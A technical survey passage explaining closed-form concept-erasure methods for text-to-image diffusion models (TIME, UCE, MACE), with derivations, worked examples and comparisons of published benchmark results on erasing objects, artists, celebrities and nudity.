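Fine-tuning the text encoder worked less well than TIME's closed-form solution. Orgad and colleagues trained the encoder for 4,000 steps to reach the same target keys and values, which took ten minutes per edit. At its best setting, fine-tuning scored 52.1% on the harmonic mean of generality and specificity, compared with 66.6% for TIME. Many of the resulting images were incoherent. The comparison doesn't cover training the cross-attention matrices themselves.

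Later editing methods still had trouble preserving neighbouring concepts. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) tested three newer methods, including UCE and ReFACT, on TIMED and measured specificities between 71.7% and 78.8%, compared with 95.6% for the unedited model.

### Limits of the method

TIME can only redirect a prompt to something the model can already draw. Its target keys and values come from the old matrices, so if the model fails at "a pack of blue roses", the edited model will fail in the same way at "a pack of roses". Orgad and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 across entries between how well the unedited model handled the explicit prompt and how well the edit worked. They had removed the 43 entries on which the model did worst, so the published scores come from favourable cases.

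The edit also doesn't change how the model fills in missing details. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) studied that process in Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*. They generated images from open prompts such as "a photo of a person", used a classifier to label attributes such as gender, and trained linear classifiers to predict the label from each layer's activity. The predictions were generally more accurate after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers. This doesn't contradict TIME's results, because TIME changes the text information so that the prompt acts as if it had named the colour, and the later layers no longer need to fill it in.

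A single value of $\lambda$ doesn't suit every edit. At $\lambda = 0.1$, some edits were too mild to carry over to related prompts, and others were so strong that they affected unrelated ones. When Orgad and colleagues used the method to rebalance gender in pictures of professions, they searched for a separate $\lambda$ for each profession. They suggested adjusting $\lambda$ automatically for each edit, but left this to future work. The online demo of *TIME* has a slider that lets users set $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 10,000.

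TIME handles one assumption at a time, which is its most serious limit for anyone who wants to erase a list of artists. The formula extends easily to multiple edits, since the editor can add the pairs from every edit to the same two sums. Orgad and colleagues tried this with 82 edits at once and $\lambda = 1000$. Efficacy was 89% and generality 75%, but specificity fell to 47%, so CLIP matched more than half of the images from negative prompts to the description with the unwanted attribute. Each added pair also shifts nearby concepts, and the ridge term does not single out any of them for protection.

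Making the edits one after another doesn't remove the interference either. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) tracked several later methods through 100 successive celebrity erasures. With one of them, SPEED, the disturbance to the value projections grew steadily, even for captions unrelated to the celebrities. It also grew for "person", the word to which the edits redirected all the names.

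## Unified Concept Editing: naming what must change and what must stay

TIME's ridge term protects all 768 directions equally, though no prompt uses most of them. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which shares two authors with TIME, lets the editor choose which concepts to protect. The editor supplies an edit set $E$ of concepts whose keys and values should change and a preserve set $P$ of concepts whose keys and values should stay the same.

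### Two lists in one objective

For each value projection, Gandikota and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\|Wc_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j\in P}\|Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\|^2 .$$

The first sum is the same as in TIME. The second measures how far the edit moves the outputs for the preserved concepts, so an editor who changes "doctor" can put "teacher" in $P$. Setting the derivative to zero and collecting the terms that contain $W$ gives

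$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^*c_i^\top + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_ic_i^\top + \sum_{P} c_jc_j^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

The key projections use the same formula with target keys in place of target values.

The inverse exists only if the embeddings in the two lists together span all 768 dimensions. Each embedding raises the rank of the second bracket by at most one, so the matrix is singular for an edit with 10 artists to erase and 100 to preserve. Gandikota and colleagues fix this by adding the 768 coordinate directions $e_j$, which they call canonical directions, to the preserve set. Scaled by $\lambda$, these directions add $\lambda I$ to the bracket, restoring the ridge term alongside the named concepts. If the preserve set contains only these directions, the solution is exactly TIME's.

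UCE also contains MEMIT's update. Put the edited embeddings side by side as the columns of $C_E$, the preserved ones as the columns of $C_P$, and let $R$ hold the residuals $v_i^* - W^{\text{old}}c_i$. Substituting $W = W^{\text{old}} + \Delta$ and cancelling the terms for the preserved concepts leaves

$$\Delta = R\,C_E^\top\big(C_EC_E^\top + C_PC_P^\top\big)^{-1}.$$

This is MEMIT's formula with $C = C_PC_P^\top$. MEMIT estimates $C$ from a sample of ordinary text, but in UCE the person editing the model builds $C$ by hand and can therefore protect a rare name as strongly as a common word.

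The matrix to invert stays 768 by 768 however long the lists are, so extra concepts add almost no time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, timed UCE at 1.5 seconds for erasing 10 celebrities and 2.1 seconds for 100. They also write the objective with a weight $\alpha$ on the erasure errors and $\beta$ on the preservation errors, so an editor can balance erasure against preservation by adjusting the weights as well as by choosing the lists.

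### What an erased name becomes

To erase a concept, the editor picks an anchor $c^*$ and sets $v_i^* = W^{\text{old}}c^*$. For an artist such as Kelly McKernan, the anchor can be "art", so that a prompt with the artist's name produces a painting in no particular style. A second kind of edit, which Gandikota and colleagues call moderation, redirects a word such as "nudity" to the empty prompt.

Both cases use the same formula and are not sharply distinct. On their project page, Gandikota and colleagues suggest either "art" or the empty prompt as the anchor for an artist. If an edit mapped all of a prompt's embeddings to those of the empty prompt, and left the empty prompt's embeddings unchanged, classifier-free guidance would have no difference to amplify. The formula's third use is to rebalance gender and race in pictures of professions, by mixing a profession's own embedding with those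 of the attributes.

UCE uses one pair of embeddings per concept, far fewer than TIME, which pairs all 77 positions in four versions of a prompt. If a name has several tokens, UCE pairs its last token with the last token of the anchor. This is a reasonable shortcut because the encoder's mask lets the last token of "Vincent van Gogh" draw on the tokens before it. But the edit affects the other tokens that carry the concept only to the extent that their embeddings overlap with the one used in the edit.

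### The neighbour, now protected

In the two-dimensional example for TIME, redirecting $c = (1, 0)$ to $c^* = (0, 1)$ with $\lambda = 0.1$ also dragged the neighbour $x = (0.8, 0.6)$ to $(0.07, 1.33)$. Now put the neighbour in the preserve set. The matrix to invert becomes

$$N = cc^\top + xx^\top + \lambda I = \begin{pmatrix} 1.74 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.46 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the edit acts on embeddings as the map

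$$M = I + (c^* - c)\,c^\top N^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.19 & 0.84 \\ 0.81 & 0.16 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With the one extra term, the neighbour moves only to $(0.66, 0.74)$, about a fifth of its previous shift. The target moves to $(0.19, 0.81)$, which is 81% of the way to the anchor instead of 91%. The neighbour now moves 17% as far as the target. No choice of $\lambda$ could achieve this in TIME, where the neighbour always moved 80% as far.

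The table shows the results under other settings, including the effect on the anchor itself. Shifts are given as fractions of the distance from target to anchor.

| Setting | Target's shift | Neighbour's shift | Anchor $(0, 1)$ goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 91% | 73% | (0, 1) |
| Neighbour preserved, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 81% | 14% | (0.84, 0.16) |
| Neighbour preserved with weight 10, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 79% | 2% | (1.02, −0.02) |
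| Neighbour preserved, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 99.7% | 0.2% | (1.33, −0.33) |

Lowering $\lambda$ now helps both named concepts but harms the anchor, which appears in neither list. A prompt for the anchor would get roughly the keys and values that the target used to have. The map is linear, and the anchor equals $(x - 0.8c)/0.6$, so moving $c$ while holding $x$ still must push the anchor the other way.

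Adding the anchor to the preserve set at $\lambda = 0.1$ brings the anchor back to $(0.21, 0.79)$, but the target then covers only 63% of the distance and the neighbour shifts by 38%. An edit in two dimensions can't meet three independent constraints, but 768 dimensions leave much more room, and an edit moves an unlisted embedding only through its component in the span of the listed ones. Still, a preserve set partly moves the damage elsewhere instead of removing it.

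The closer a neighbour is to the target, the larger the weight change needed to protect it. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, protecting a neighbour at an angle $\theta$ to the target (both of length 1) makes the whole weight change $1/\sin\theta$ times as large, which is 1.67 times in the example and about 5.8 times at 10 degrees.

ROME's spillover formula, with $C$ now built from the preserve set and $\lambda I$, gives the ratio between a preserved embedding's shift and the target's. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) derive this ratio for a single edit in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* and use it to warn that an optimal least-squares solution can still damage the concepts it is supposed to preserve. Li and colleagues argue that the total preservation error always stays above some positive number. Their proof misses one case, because preserved embeddings at right angles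 to every target don't move at all, but this exception hardly applies to related concepts such as Van Gogh and Monet.

A preserve set is also limited, even when the formula preserves its entries perfectly, because it protects particular vectors and a word has many. The encoder's output for "church" depends on the word's position and the words before it, so the vector in the preserve set differs somewhat from the one a user's prompt produces. Zhang and colleagues blame this difference for the small losses that remained when they forced the change for every preserved vector to be exactly zero.

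### One map for every layer

UCE's solution factors into the old matrix and an embedding map $M$, as TIME's does, because the target for a preserved concept is also the old matrix times an embedding, in this case its own. With the canonical directions written as $\lambda I$, the solution is

$$W = W^{\text{old}}M, \qquad M = \Big(\sum_E c_i^*c_i^\top + \sum_P c_jc_j^\top + \lambda I\Big)\Big(\sum_E c_ic_i^\top + \sum_P c_jc_j^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}.$$

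If the editor uses the same lists and the same $\lambda$ for every matrix, the edited matrices again share one $M$. A U-Net edited with UCE therefore behaves exactly like an unedited one that receives $Mc$ in place of each text embedding $c$, including the embeddings of the empty prompt.

This equivalence follows from the formula, though Gandikota and colleagues don't present it as a result. Parts of it appear in later work. Li and colleagues write UCE's update as $W$ times a matrix built only from embeddings, which is the same factorisation. Zhang and colleagues mention that, in their own closed-form method, all layers share the anchors and the preserve set.

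The difference between $M$ and the identity is

$$M - I = \sum_{E}(c_i^* - c_i)\,c_i^\top N^{-1},$$

where $N$ is the matrix that the formula inverts. For one erased concept, the edit reads a single number from each embedding, $c^\top N^{-1}x$, and shifts the embedding by that multiple of $c^* - c$. The preserve set affects only how the edit computes the number. It has no influence on the direction of the shift, which depends on the target and the anchor alone. So although the edit overwrites roughly 19 million weights, two vectors of 768 numbers each determine everything it does.

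The factorisation helps explain what UCE leaves behind. The U-Net can still turn text embeddings into pictures as it did before, and the edit alters those embeddings before they reach it. This fits the tests by Lu and colleagues, in which the edited model could often still finish a picture of the erased concept that the original model had begun. The factorisation also means that if $M$ is invertible, a single embedding restores the concept's old keys and values in every layer. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) solves for such an embedding across all the edited matrices and uses it to get nude images from a model in which UCE had erased "nudity".

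The equivalence depends on taking each layer's target values from that layer's original outputs for another text embedding. A method that searches for a separate target value in each layer, or trains the projections by gradient descent, generally has no single $M$ that works for every layer.

### The results of 2023

Gandikota and colleagues tested object erasure on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection that includes churches, golf balls and French horns. They erased one class at a time, generated 500 images per class and used a ResNet-50 image classifier to identify the objects. They compared their method with ESD-u, a variant of the fine-tuning method Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) that trains every part of the U-Net except cross-attention.

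| | Unedited model | UCE | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased class recognised | 78.2% | 2.6% | 12.6% |
| Other classes recognised | 78.2% | 79.8% | 63.2% |

Erasure was least effective for the garbage truck, which was still recognised in 14.8% of images, and the church, at 8.4%. Erasing all ten classes together reduced accuracy to 4.0% and lowered the CLIP score on MS-COCO captions only slightly, from 31.32 to 31.02.

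These are strong numbers for an edit without training, but the experiment doesn't test the preserve set. Gandikota and colleagues left it empty of named concepts to see how much the edit would interfere with unprotected objects. Without named concepts, UCE reduces to TIME's formula, so the good score on other classes came from a single pair of embeddings and a ridge term. Oddly, the other classes became easier to recognise after nine of the ten edits, and erasing the cassette player raised their score from 85.1% to 90.3%. Chance would rarely produce a rise that large over thousands of images, and nothing in the formula would lead us to expect one.

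The preserve set matters more in Unified Concept Editing's tests with artists. The method erased up to 100 styles before general image quality suffered, while protecting hundreds of other names.

Nudity was harder to remove. Gandikota and colleagues generated images from the I2P prompts and counted those in which NudeNet detected nudity. UCE reduced the count by 49%, about as much as ESD-x, the ESD variant that trains only cross-attention. ESD-u reduced it by 64%. A combined model, in which they also erased artists and rebalanced professions, reduced it by 58%, so the additional edits didn't weaken the removal of nudity.

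A plausible reason for the modest result is that many I2P prompts lead to nudity without using the word. The edit redirects the word itself and affects other phrases only where their embeddings overlap with the word's. But UCE changed ordinary images less than ESD did. On MS-COCO captions, its images differed from the original model's by an LPIPS distance of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for ESD-x and 0.23 for ESD-u.

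### UCE as a baseline

UCE has become a standard baseline for newer methods. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) includes it because it needs no retraining and works on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. Some newer models lack these layers. For the more recent generator FLUX, Zhang and colleagues apply UCE to embedding layers instead, as do Sun, Yu and colleagues in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026).

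In later tests UCE still removes most objects, but less completely than in 2023:

| Test | Erased class, before | Erased class, after UCE | Change on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 78.2% | 2.6% | +1.6 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 85.9% | 7.8% | −6.7 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 86.0% | 10.5% | −5.1 points |
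| Zhang and colleagues, FLUX | 90.6% | 23.9% | −2.2 points |
| Sun and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 98.6% | 13.5% | −0.2 points |

The first four rows use the same ten objects. Sun and colleagues used the ten classes of CIFAR-10, such as "airplane" and "cat", and classified the pictures with CLIP. Their average combines results ranging from 2.4% for the cat to 40.3% for the airplane.

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Zhang and colleagues merged near-identical labels, so a picture labelled "tape player" counts as a cassette player. This raised the unedited model's score on that object from 15.6% in 2023 to 78.0%, so the earlier drop from 15.6% to zero was weaker evidence of erasure than it looked.

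In Zhang and colleagues' test on version 1.4, two objects account for most of UCE's remaining failures. After UCE, the classifier still recognised the golf ball in 56% of images and the cassette player in 12%, while the other eight objects averaged 1.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the last-token rule. UCE's official code changes "ball" but not "golf", so the model receives something like "golf sphere" and still draws golf balls.

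When they redirected all the tokens, the erased class fell from 12.0% to 2.0%, and the loss on other classes shrank from 20.8 to 16.2 points. They attribute these figures to the golf ball in their appendix, but the starting values match those for the cassette player in their main results.

The last-token rule can't be the whole explanation, because Gandikota and colleagues describe the same rule and their golf ball was recognisable in only 0.8% of images. The anchor may also matter, since Zhang and colleagues redirected the golf ball to "sphere" and the church to "temple", which look rather like the originals. But their own method used the same anchors and erased the golf ball completely. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) also found UCE weak on these objects, with the golf ball at 68.5% and the church at 25%.

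Studies also disagree about how well UCE erases styles. Li and colleagues found that erasing Van Gogh with UCE barely lowered the CLIP score for his name, from 28.75 to 28.10. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the share of images that CLIP matched to Van Gogh fell from 63% to 7%.

The results conflict most sharply on celebrities. Li and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both erased 100 celebrities, kept another 100, and used the same face detector on 500 images from each group. After UCE, the detector recognised none of the erased celebrities in Li and colleagues' test, but only 20.9% of the kept ones. In Sun and colleagues' test, it still recognised 58.7% of the erased celebrities, along with 76.8% of the kept ones.

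The same formula can produce both outcomes. Weighting erasure heavily relative to preservation pushes towards the first, and the opposite choice pushes towards the second. The anchor, the prompts that supply the embeddings and the contents of the preserve set can also shift the balance, so a single score for UCE applies only to the configuration tested.

Later results on nudity agree better with the original results. Sun and colleagues found that the unedited model produced sexual content for 52% of the I2P prompts. After UCE, the rate was 24%, a reduction of 54%. On FLUX, it fell from 44% to 30%.

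*STAGE* (2026) also applies UCE beyond images, as a baseline for TRELLIS, which generates three-dimensional objects from text. It edits keys and values in 28 cross-attention layers per stage of the model. Each edit uses 120 pairs of erase and anchor prompts and maps all the erase prompts to the average anchor embedding. It includes no additional prompts to preserve, so the comparison, like the 2023 object test, omits the list of protected concepts that distinguishes UCE from TIME.

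## Removing traces from neighbouring words: MACE

UCE edits the last token of a concept's name, but the text encoder has already copied much of the concept into other tokens. Lu and colleagues, who introduced MACE (Mass Concept Erasure) in 2024, showed this by giving Stable Diffusion 1.4 a prompt about a puppy and replacing the embedding of "puppy" with that of the final end token. The model still drew a puppy, and the attention maps of the remaining words followed its outline.

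The end token carries the meaning of the whole prompt, so the vector swapped in also contained information about the puppy. The demonstration still holds, because every prompt has an end token. Lu and colleagues call the traces of a concept in other tokens residual information, and say they cause edits to work on one phrasing and fail on another.

MACE removes traces of a concept from the surrounding words with a closed-form edit, weakens the concept's name with a short training run, and uses another closed-form edit to merge the results for many concepts. It is therefore a hybrid, and papers classify it differently. Kim and Qi list it under closed-form editing, while *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* puts it among the training-based methods. Lu and colleagues, who introduced MACE, call it a finetuning framework.

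### Cleaning the surrounding words

The editor needs prompts that contain the target's name and copies of them in which a generic word replaces it. For "cat", Lu and colleagues used "forest". In the prompt "a cat sleeping on a sofa", the word "sleeping" has an embedding $c_i$ that carries a trace of the cat. After "forest", the same word has a different embedding, $c_i^*$. The refined projection $W'$ should treat the first like the second:

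$$\sum_i \|W'c_i - W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\|^2 + \lambda_1\sum_j \|W'c_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\|^2 .$$

This is UCE's objective with different lists. TIME also pairs the tokens of two prompts, but it includes the word whose meaning should change, whereas MACE leaves the name out of the first sum to avoid disturbing other concepts that share it. As in TIME, the targets for pairs before the changed word are the current outputs.

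The preserve set in the second sum comes from MS-COCO captions. As with MEMIT's sample of Wikipedia text, the editor computes the sums over these captions once and reuses them for every edit. There are so many captions that they almost certainly span all 768 dimensions, which makes the matrix invertible without a ridge term. An editor can also add particular names to the preserve set with their own weight. The captions mention everyday objects such as cats and airplanes, so they would protect these objects from removal. To remove such objects, Lu and colleagues went back to the plain ridge term.

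A simplified case shows what the refinement does to an embedding. Suppose $c$ and $c^*$ both have length 1 and lie at an angle $\theta$, and the preserve set holds $c^*$ fixed. Let $n$ be the unit vector at right angles to $c^*$ that points towards $c$. The smallest change that sends $c$ to $c^*$ is then the map

$$M = I - nn^\top + \tan(\theta/2)\,c^*n^\top .$$

For a small angle, the last term nearly vanishes, and the map deletes the component along $n$ from every embedding. This component is what "cat" had added to "sleeping". The embedding of "cat" probably has a component along $n$ too, so its keys and values would also change. Lu and colleagues describe them as unchanged, but no term in the objective keeps them fixed.

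### Weakening the name itself

The next stage trains one LoRA for each concept, a small low-rank addition to each key and value projection. Lu and colleagues first generate eight images of the concept with the original model. Grounded-SAM, a segmentation tool, marks the region that the concept occupies in each. They add noise to the images, pass them through the refined model, and read off how strongly each image position attends to the tokens of the name. Training then reduces that attention inside the marked region:

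$$\sum_{i\in S}\sum_l \|A_{t,l}^{i}\odot B\|_F^2 .$$

Here $S$ is the set of the name's tokens, $A_{t,l}^{i}$ is the attention map for token $i$ in layer $l$ at noise level $t$, and $B$ is the marked region. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two grids, so attention outside the region adds nothing to the loss. Training takes 50 steps per concept, or 120 for nudity.

Each LoRA has rank 1, so it is a single outer product, like UCE's change for one concept. But training produces a separate LoRA for each matrix, so after this stage MACE generally has no single embedding map shared by all layers.

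A layer's attention map depends on its keys and not on its values. Changing $W_v$ can reduce the loss only indirectly, by altering the image features that later layers use as queries. Lu and colleagues tested the two projections separately while erasing 100 celebrities:

| Trained projections | Erased faces still recognised | Kept faces recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Keys only, 50 steps | 12.7% | 80.5% |
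| Values only, 50 steps | 0.8% | 38.7% |
| Values only, 5 steps | 12.7% | 80.5% |
| Keys and values, 50 steps | 4.3% | 84.6% |

Training the values alone for the full 50 steps damages most of the other faces, and stopping early does only as well as training the keys alone.

Shared names pose another problem. Erasing Bill Clinton should leave Bill Murray alone, yet both prompts contain "Bill". Lu and colleagues argue that the early denoising steps settle on a vague face that could belong to anyone, and that the identity emerges later. They therefore draw the noise level for training from a distribution concentrated on the later part of generation:

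$$\xi(t) = \frac{1}{Z}\Big[\sigma\big(0.05\,(t-200)\big) - \sigma\big(0.05\,(t-400)\big)\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $t$ runs from 1,000 for pure noise down to 0 for a finished picture. About 86% of the draws fall between 200 and 400, which corresponds roughly to steps 31 to 40 of a 50-step generation.

The changed weights act from the first step on, not just at the sampled steps. The sampling only determines which half-finished pictures the training uses. Lu and colleagues say it helps most when many targets share words and adds little when there are few targets or their names don't overlap.

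### Merging a hundred modules

Adding up the LoRAs with weights that sum to 1 is the obvious way to combine them. But each module then acts on every prompt, including prompts about people it was never trained on. MACE instead looks for one matrix $\hat W$ that reproduces each module's output on that module's own concept:

$$\sum_{i}\sum_j \|\hat Wc_{ij} - (W'+\Delta_i)\,c_{ij}\|^2 + \lambda_2\sum_j\|\hat Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\|^2 .$$

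The vectors $c_{ij}$ are the embeddings of the $i$-th target phrase and $\Delta_i$ is its LoRA. As in MEMIT, gradient descent finds the desired outputs and a least-squares formula stores them. The modules can erase different kinds of concepts. In one example, Lu and colleagues erased Bill Clinton's face and the style of the artist Brent Heighton from the same model.

They measured the contribution of the parts on 100 celebrities, with another 100 to keep. A face detector checked 2,500 images from each group.

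| Version | Erased faces still recognised | Kept faces recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| Closed-form refinement alone | 67.8% | 85.1% |
| Refinement and LoRAs, weighted sum | 0.1% | 32.2% |
| Refinement and LoRAs, closed-form merge | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| Full method, with training on later steps | 4.3% | 84.6% |

The refinement alone leaves two thirds of the target faces recognisable, unsurprisingly, since it deliberately excludes the names. More strikingly, the full method erases nearly all the targets while keeping almost as many of the other faces as the refinement does.

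The weighted sum is more destructive than its formula suggests. With 100 modules, the average weight is 1/100, so a single module should have little effect. Presumably the modules all push in similar directions, against whatever celebrity names have in common, so their combined effect damages famous faces in general. The closed-form merge nearly doubles the share of kept faces but loses some erasure. Concentrating the training on later steps then improves both erasure and the share of kept faces, raising the latter by 22.8 points.

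Every edited version in the table includes the refinement, so the ablation never tests LoRAs without it. The puppy experiment shows that residual information can produce an image, but we can't tell from the table how much of MACE's success comes from removing that information.

The 84.6% measures how well MACE preserves celebrities it was explicitly set to preserve. All 100 celebrities to keep were in the preserve set, with a weight of 20, while the general captions had a weight of 0.0001. MACE could do worse at preserving celebrities who were in neither the erase set nor the preserve set.

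### The results of 2024

To test object erasure, Lu and colleagues erased the ten CIFAR-10 classes one at a time and used CLIP to classify 200 images for each class and synonym. The harmonic mean combines CLIP's failure rates on the erased class and its synonyms with its accuracy on the other classes.

| | Unedited model | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased class recognised | 98.6% | 13.5% | 8.5% |
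| Three synonyms recognised | 83.6% | 23.2% | 10.5% |
| Other nine classes recognised | 98.6% | 98.5% | 97.4% |
| Harmonic mean | not applicable | 85.5 | 92.6 |

Most of MACE's advantage over UCE is on synonyms, where better generality should show up, but the advantage varies by concept. After UCE had erased "truck", CLIP still recognised a truck in 50% of the images for synonyms such as "lorry", compared with 9.4% after MACE. For "cat", UCE did slightly better than MACE overall.

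Some of the gap may come from tuning. MACE's preservation weight varied by class, from 0.1 for the truck to 1,000 for the airplane, cat and ship, whereas UCE ran with its recommended settings. The UCE averages here are identical to those Sun and colleagues reported in 2026 for the same ten classes, so both tables probably report the same measurement of UCE.

To remove nudity, Lu and colleagues erased "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual", replacing them with "a person wearing clothes". They then counted NudeNet's detections in images from the I2P prompts:

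| | All detections | Breasts (female), buttocks and genitalia | CLIP score on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 743 | 320 | 31.34 |
| UCE | 182 | 51 | 30.85 |
| ESD-u | 123 | 34 | 30.21 |
| MACE | 111 | 27 | 29.41 |

The total includes armpits, bellies and feet, and feet alone account for 39 of MACE's 111 detections. The narrower count ranks the methods in the same order, but it doesn't show that NudeNet found male genitalia seven times both before and after the edit. MACE removed more but had the lowest CLIP score of the four, meaning its images matched ordinary captions less well. Its FID of 13.42 was still slightly better than the original model's 14.04.

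MACE also performed best at erasing 100 artists' styles. Its CLIP score was 5.99 points higher for kept artists than for erased ones, compared with a gap of 4.39 points for UCE.

### Later measurements and what MACE costs

Two later papers reran the test with 100 celebrities. Li and colleagues used it to compare MACE with their own method, SPEED. *SELECT* (2025) used it to study the choice of anchor.

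| Test of MACE | Erased faces, before and after | Kept faces, before and after | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 96.5% → 4.3% | 93.9% → 84.6% | 89.8 |
| Li and colleagues | 90.2% → 4.8% | 89.7% → 80.2% | 87.1 |
| *SELECT* | 94.0% → 2.5% | 92.6% → 79.0% | 87.3 |

The result holds up well, especially compared with the conflicting figures for UCE on the same task. Li and colleagues report a lower score for kept faces, mostly because their starting score was lower. Their loss was 9.5 points, close to the original 9.3. *SELECT* reports a larger loss of 13.6 points.

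Newer methods have scored higher than MACE on this test. The fully closed-form method SPEED reached a harmonic mean of 89.6 in Li and colleagues' comparison. *Semantic Surgery* (2025), a zero-shot method, reports 96.5, with about 0.5% of erased faces and 93.6% of kept faces recognised. It takes its figure for MACE, about 89.2, from the 2024 paper.

The choice of anchor matters most for nudity. With "a person wearing clothes" as the anchor, the rerun in *SELECT* cut NudeNet's detections from 647 to 80, in line with the original result. More specific anchors, such as "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves", cut them to 33 but raised FID on ordinary captions from 9.20 to 14.28. For celebrities, replacing "a person" with an anchor chosen for each name lowered recognition of the erased faces from 2.5% to 1.6%, but also lowered recognition of the kept faces from 79.0% to 76.9%.

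When a single concept is erased, MACE alters neighbouring concepts much more than UCE does. Li and colleagues erased Snoopy and used FID to compare pictures of other cartoon characters before and after the edit. For Mickey Mouse, the FID was 106 with MACE and 25 with UCE. MACE did suppress Snoopy more strongly, lowering the CLIP score from 28.5 to 20.9, compared with 23.2 for UCE. MACE also altered neighbouring art styles more, with an FID of 70 for pictures in the style of Picasso after Van Gogh was erased, compared with 43 for UCE.

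These results are consistent with the celebrity test, where MACE had an explicit list of faces to protect. Its published recipe for objects has no such list and relies on the ridge term instead. If Li and colleagues used that recipe for Snoopy, Mickey Mouse had no special protection.

Training also makes MACE far slower than a purely closed-form edit. In Li and colleagues' timings, MACE took 207 seconds to remove 10 celebrities, 936 for 50 and 1,736 for 100, or about 17 to 21 seconds per concept. UCE took 2.1 seconds for all 100 and SPEED took 5. Concept Ablation, which trains the model throughout, took 9,000 seconds. Half an hour matters little to a developer who edits a model once before release, but more to a service that has to act on removal requests as they arrive.

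The method also depends on an older generator design. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* explains that Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, unlike Stable Diffusion 1.4, update the text embeddings in every layer, together with the image. Cleaning the encoder's output once would therefore not stop later layers from spreading a concept from its name to the words around it.

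## Why many edits fit in one solution, and when they stop fitting

UCE can erase a hundred names in about two seconds because every concept, erased or preserved, adds to the same two sums, whereas MACE trains a separate module for each concept. The shared sums are also why a long enough list of concepts ruins the model's pictures.

### Two sums and one inverse

UCE's embedding map can be written as $M = S^*S^{-1}$. The matrix that the formula inverts is

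$$S = \lambda I + \sum_E c_ic_i^\top + \sum_P c_jc_j^\top ,$$

and $S^*$ is the same sum with $c_i^*c_i^\top$ in place of $c_ic_i^\top$ for each erased concept. To erase another artist, the editor adds $c^*c^\top$ to $S^*$ and $cc^\top$ to $S$, and still has only one matrix to invert.

The order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter, so the hundredth name counts as much as the first. If one edit redirects "Bill Clinton" while another entry preserves "Bill Murray", the solution minimises their combined error, whichever was added first. Anyone who keeps the sums can also reverse an erasure exactly by subtracting its two terms and solving again.

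Fine-tuning keeps no such record. Lu and colleagues describe two ways it fails on long lists of concepts. Training on one concept after another makes the model lose what it learned earlier, and training on all of them together makes the concepts interfere. Gandikota and colleagues ran into the first problem when they compared UCE with the fine-tuning methods ESD and SDD. Erasing artists in sequence, with 1,000 training steps each, damaged the model, so they capped training at 1,000 steps for the whole list, which is ten steps per artist for a list of 100.

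Closed-form edits have the same problem if the editor discards the sums. Suppose an editor erases one artist, saves the new weights, and later applies the formula to a second artist with only a ridge term for protection. The second objective has no term for the first artist. For example, let the artists' embeddings be $c_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $c_2 = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$, with the anchor $(0, 0, 1)$ and a negligible $\lambda$. The first edit sends $c_1$ exactly to the anchor. The second sends $c_2$ there too, but it also moves $c_1$ to $(0, -0.48, 1.16)$, about a third as far from the anchor as it was originally. A joint solution sends both embeddings exactly to the anchor.

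Sequential editing needs only $S$ to avoid this. If $W_1$ is the current matrix and $v^*$ is the new target value, computed from the original weights, the update

$$W_2 = W_1 + (v^* - W_1c)\,c^\top\,(S + cc^\top)^{-1}$$

gives exactly the matrix that a joint solution would have given. This is MEMIT's formula with the earlier edits included among the protected associations. A service that receives removal requests one at a time could therefore process them as they arrive, provided it stores $S$ along with the weights.

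### How much room 768 dimensions leave

A projection matrix for Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 columns, so fixing its output for 768 linearly independent embeddings determines the whole matrix. Any further embedding is a linear combination of those 768, so its output is determined as well. Preserved concepts count toward this limit just as erased ones do.

Overwriting 32 matrices doesn't create 32 times the room. UCE's matrices all share one embedding map, so they all face the same 768-dimensional limit.

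Least squares doesn't stop at the limit, but its compromises get worse. For MEMIT, the fraction $s/(1+s)$ gave the distance that a single edit covers against a set of protected keys. In a joint solution it has a related meaning. Let $x_i$ be any embedding on either list, and compute

$$s_i = x_i^\top\,(S - x_ix_i^\top)^{-1}x_i ,$$

where the bracket contains every other listed concept and the ridge term. The edited output for $x_i$ is then a weighted combination of all the desired outputs, plus a remnant of the old output from the ridge term, and $s_i/(1+s_i)$ is the weight on the concept's own desired output. These weights have a fixed budget:

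$$\sum_i \frac{s_i}{1+s_i} = \sum_{k=1}^{768}\frac{\mu_k}{\mu_k+\lambda} \le 768 ,$$

where $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_{768}$ are the eigenvalues of the sum of $x_ix_i^\top$ over both lists. Each eigenvalue measures how heavily the listed embeddings use one direction. With 1,000 concepts, the average weight can be at most 0.77, and with 5,000 it can be at most 0.15. The other concepts' targets and the old weights increasingly determine the result.

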